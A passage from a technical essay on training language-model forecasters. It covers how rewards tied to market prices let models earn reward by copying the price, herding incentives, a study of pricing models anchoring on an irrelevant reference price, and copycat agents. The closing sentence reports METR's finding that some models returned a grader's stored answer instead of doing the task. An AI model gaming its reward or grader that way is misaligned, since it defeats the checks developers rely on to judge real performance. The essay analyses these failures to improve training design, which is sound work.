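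Developers have also used the market price as the training target instead of as an input. A price is available immediately and is less noisy than a single outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from the prices of heavily traded markets than from final outcomes. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe this as accepting bias in exchange for less noise, since prices may reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. If the price is also in the prompt, a model can earn a perfect reward by copying it. Even if it is not, a model that correctly disagrees with the market loses reward by saying so, as it would under the scoring rules that use other people's forecasts as the target.

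*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market forecasts will struggle to surpass them, and recommends training on outcomes as well. It suggests rewarding accuracy and also penalizing distance from the market's forecast, which encourages herding. For example, if the penalty is half the squared distance from the market price, a model whose own estimate is 60% when the price is 70% maximizes its expected reward by reporting 63.3%. The paper also describes an earlier approach in which, if the market's forecast was 60% and the event happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counts as correct. If that rule is symmetric and includes the ends of the range, copying the market's forecast always counts as correct.

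Another option is to train on questions that have no market, such as the 100,000 generated questions that Turtel and colleagues added. Their result improved from 0.199, for ReMax trained on the original 10,000 questions, to 0.190, but the final version also combined seven forecasts, so the improvement may not be due to the extra questions. Unpriced questions usually still have a baseline that a model can repeat, such as last year's figure or the long-run frequency. Xu and colleagues note that rewards based only on outcomes may lead some models to settle on such base rates. But research can improve on a crude baseline more than on a market price, so it earns a larger reward.

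### Rewarding incremental information over many questions

A developer could instead reward a model for how much information its forecasts add to the market price across a batch of questions. This can be measured, as on ForecastBench, by fitting the forecasts and the price together to the outcomes. A model that copied the price would earn nothing, while a model less accurate than the market could still earn a reward.

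However, this reward doesn't require the forecasts to be honest probabilities, because the fitting process can undo a consistent distortion. If a model reported 10% whenever it believed 90%, and reversed all its other forecasts in the same way, the fitted constant would change sign and the reward would be the same. The developer could add a Brier reward to keep the forecasts honest, but a model that is shown the price would again earn most of the Brier reward by copying it.

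The reward would also be very noisy. In a batch the size of a ForecastBench round, pure noise improves the fit more, on average, than the models' real information did. Subtracting the expected effect of noise would not help GRPO, because that effect is the same for every batch of answers to the same questions. Even when the reward reflects real information, it does not show which of the 250 forecasts supplied that information.

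A simpler version fixes the weights beforehand. Suppose the reward is the Brier score of a combined forecast, with a weight of three-quarters on the price and one-quarter on the model's report. If the price is 70% and the model's own estimate is 75%, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting 90%, which brings the combination to 75%. The developer can reverse this exaggeration because its size is known. But if the model's estimate is 80%, even a report of 100% brings the combination only to 77.5%.

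Training only on questions where the market price turned out badly wrong teaches the model to contradict the market whether or not it has a reason to. Suppose events priced at 80% happen 80% of the time. If the developer keeps only the questions where the price was more than 50 points from the outcome, none of the remaining events priced at 80% happened, so the model learns to answer 0% when the price is 80%.

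Selecting tasks by their outcomes can also distort a test. Guo and colleagues kept stock-forecasting tasks only if the evidence available at the time supported the stock's later move. In their final test period, a simple rule that follows recent price trends scored 42.5 on the selected tasks and 28.3 on all the candidates. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing questions using facts known beforehand, such as low trading volume or a price near 50%.

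### An irrelevant reference price

A model trained without a supplied value may still copy one that appears in its prompts after training. Tran and Yu tested this in October 2026 with their pricing models. In their simulated market, two firms repeatedly set prices for a product that costs 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, and most of the trained models settled at 2.00 when paired with copies of themselves. After training, Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every prompt and gave no reason to follow it.

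Before training, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, charged exactly 1.34 in 51% of first periods when given this line. Of 19 trained versions, 16 did so in at least 97% of first periods, although none did without the line. Twelve then kept to 1.34 in at least 90% of all periods. This was costly, because at the game's standard settings, two firms that charge 1.34 earn about half as much as two that charge 2.00. The particular number did not seem to matter. When Tran and Yu changed the reference price to 1.70 for one trained version, it charged 1.70 in every first period.

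Among the other models, all six trained versions of the larger Qwen3-4B charged 1.34 in the first period and kept that price. Trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B charged exactly 1.34 in at most 18% of first periods, but they generally charged less when the line was present.

A reward for repeating the reference price can't explain these results, because the line giving that price never appeared in these models' training. Tran and Yu think training sharpens tendencies a model already has, and the untrained model already copied the reference price about half the time. Some versions had also learned to match their rival's last price, another number in the prompt, but versions that ignored their rival's price cuts copied the reference price just as readily.

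Tran and Yu also trained one model with the line in every prompt. It learned to charge close to the competitive price instead of 1.34. A reward can therefore teach a model to ignore a bad reference, although this is only one run. A market price is usually a good reference, so a reward for accuracy would tend to teach a model to follow it.

The models were small and played a pricing game, so larger forecasting models may respond differently. The results are still a reason not to assume that a model trained without prices will be unaffected by a price in its prompt. A developer can check by inserting a false price into the prompt and measuring how far the forecasts move towards it.

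### Copying outside forecasting

A similar problem occurs in *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to predict what an expert will do next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that can infer the expert's previous action from recent observations. Experts usually continue what they are doing. If a driver changes her action at only one moment in twenty, a program that repeats her previous action predicts 95% of her actions correctly. But once the program controls a car, it may stay at a green light because it was stationary a moment earlier. The paper's remedy, which resembles withholding the price, is to train the program to discard information about the previous action except where it helps to predict the next one.

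Programs that grade a model's work can also expose a value that the model can repeat. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models had returned a grader's stored answer instead of doing the task.
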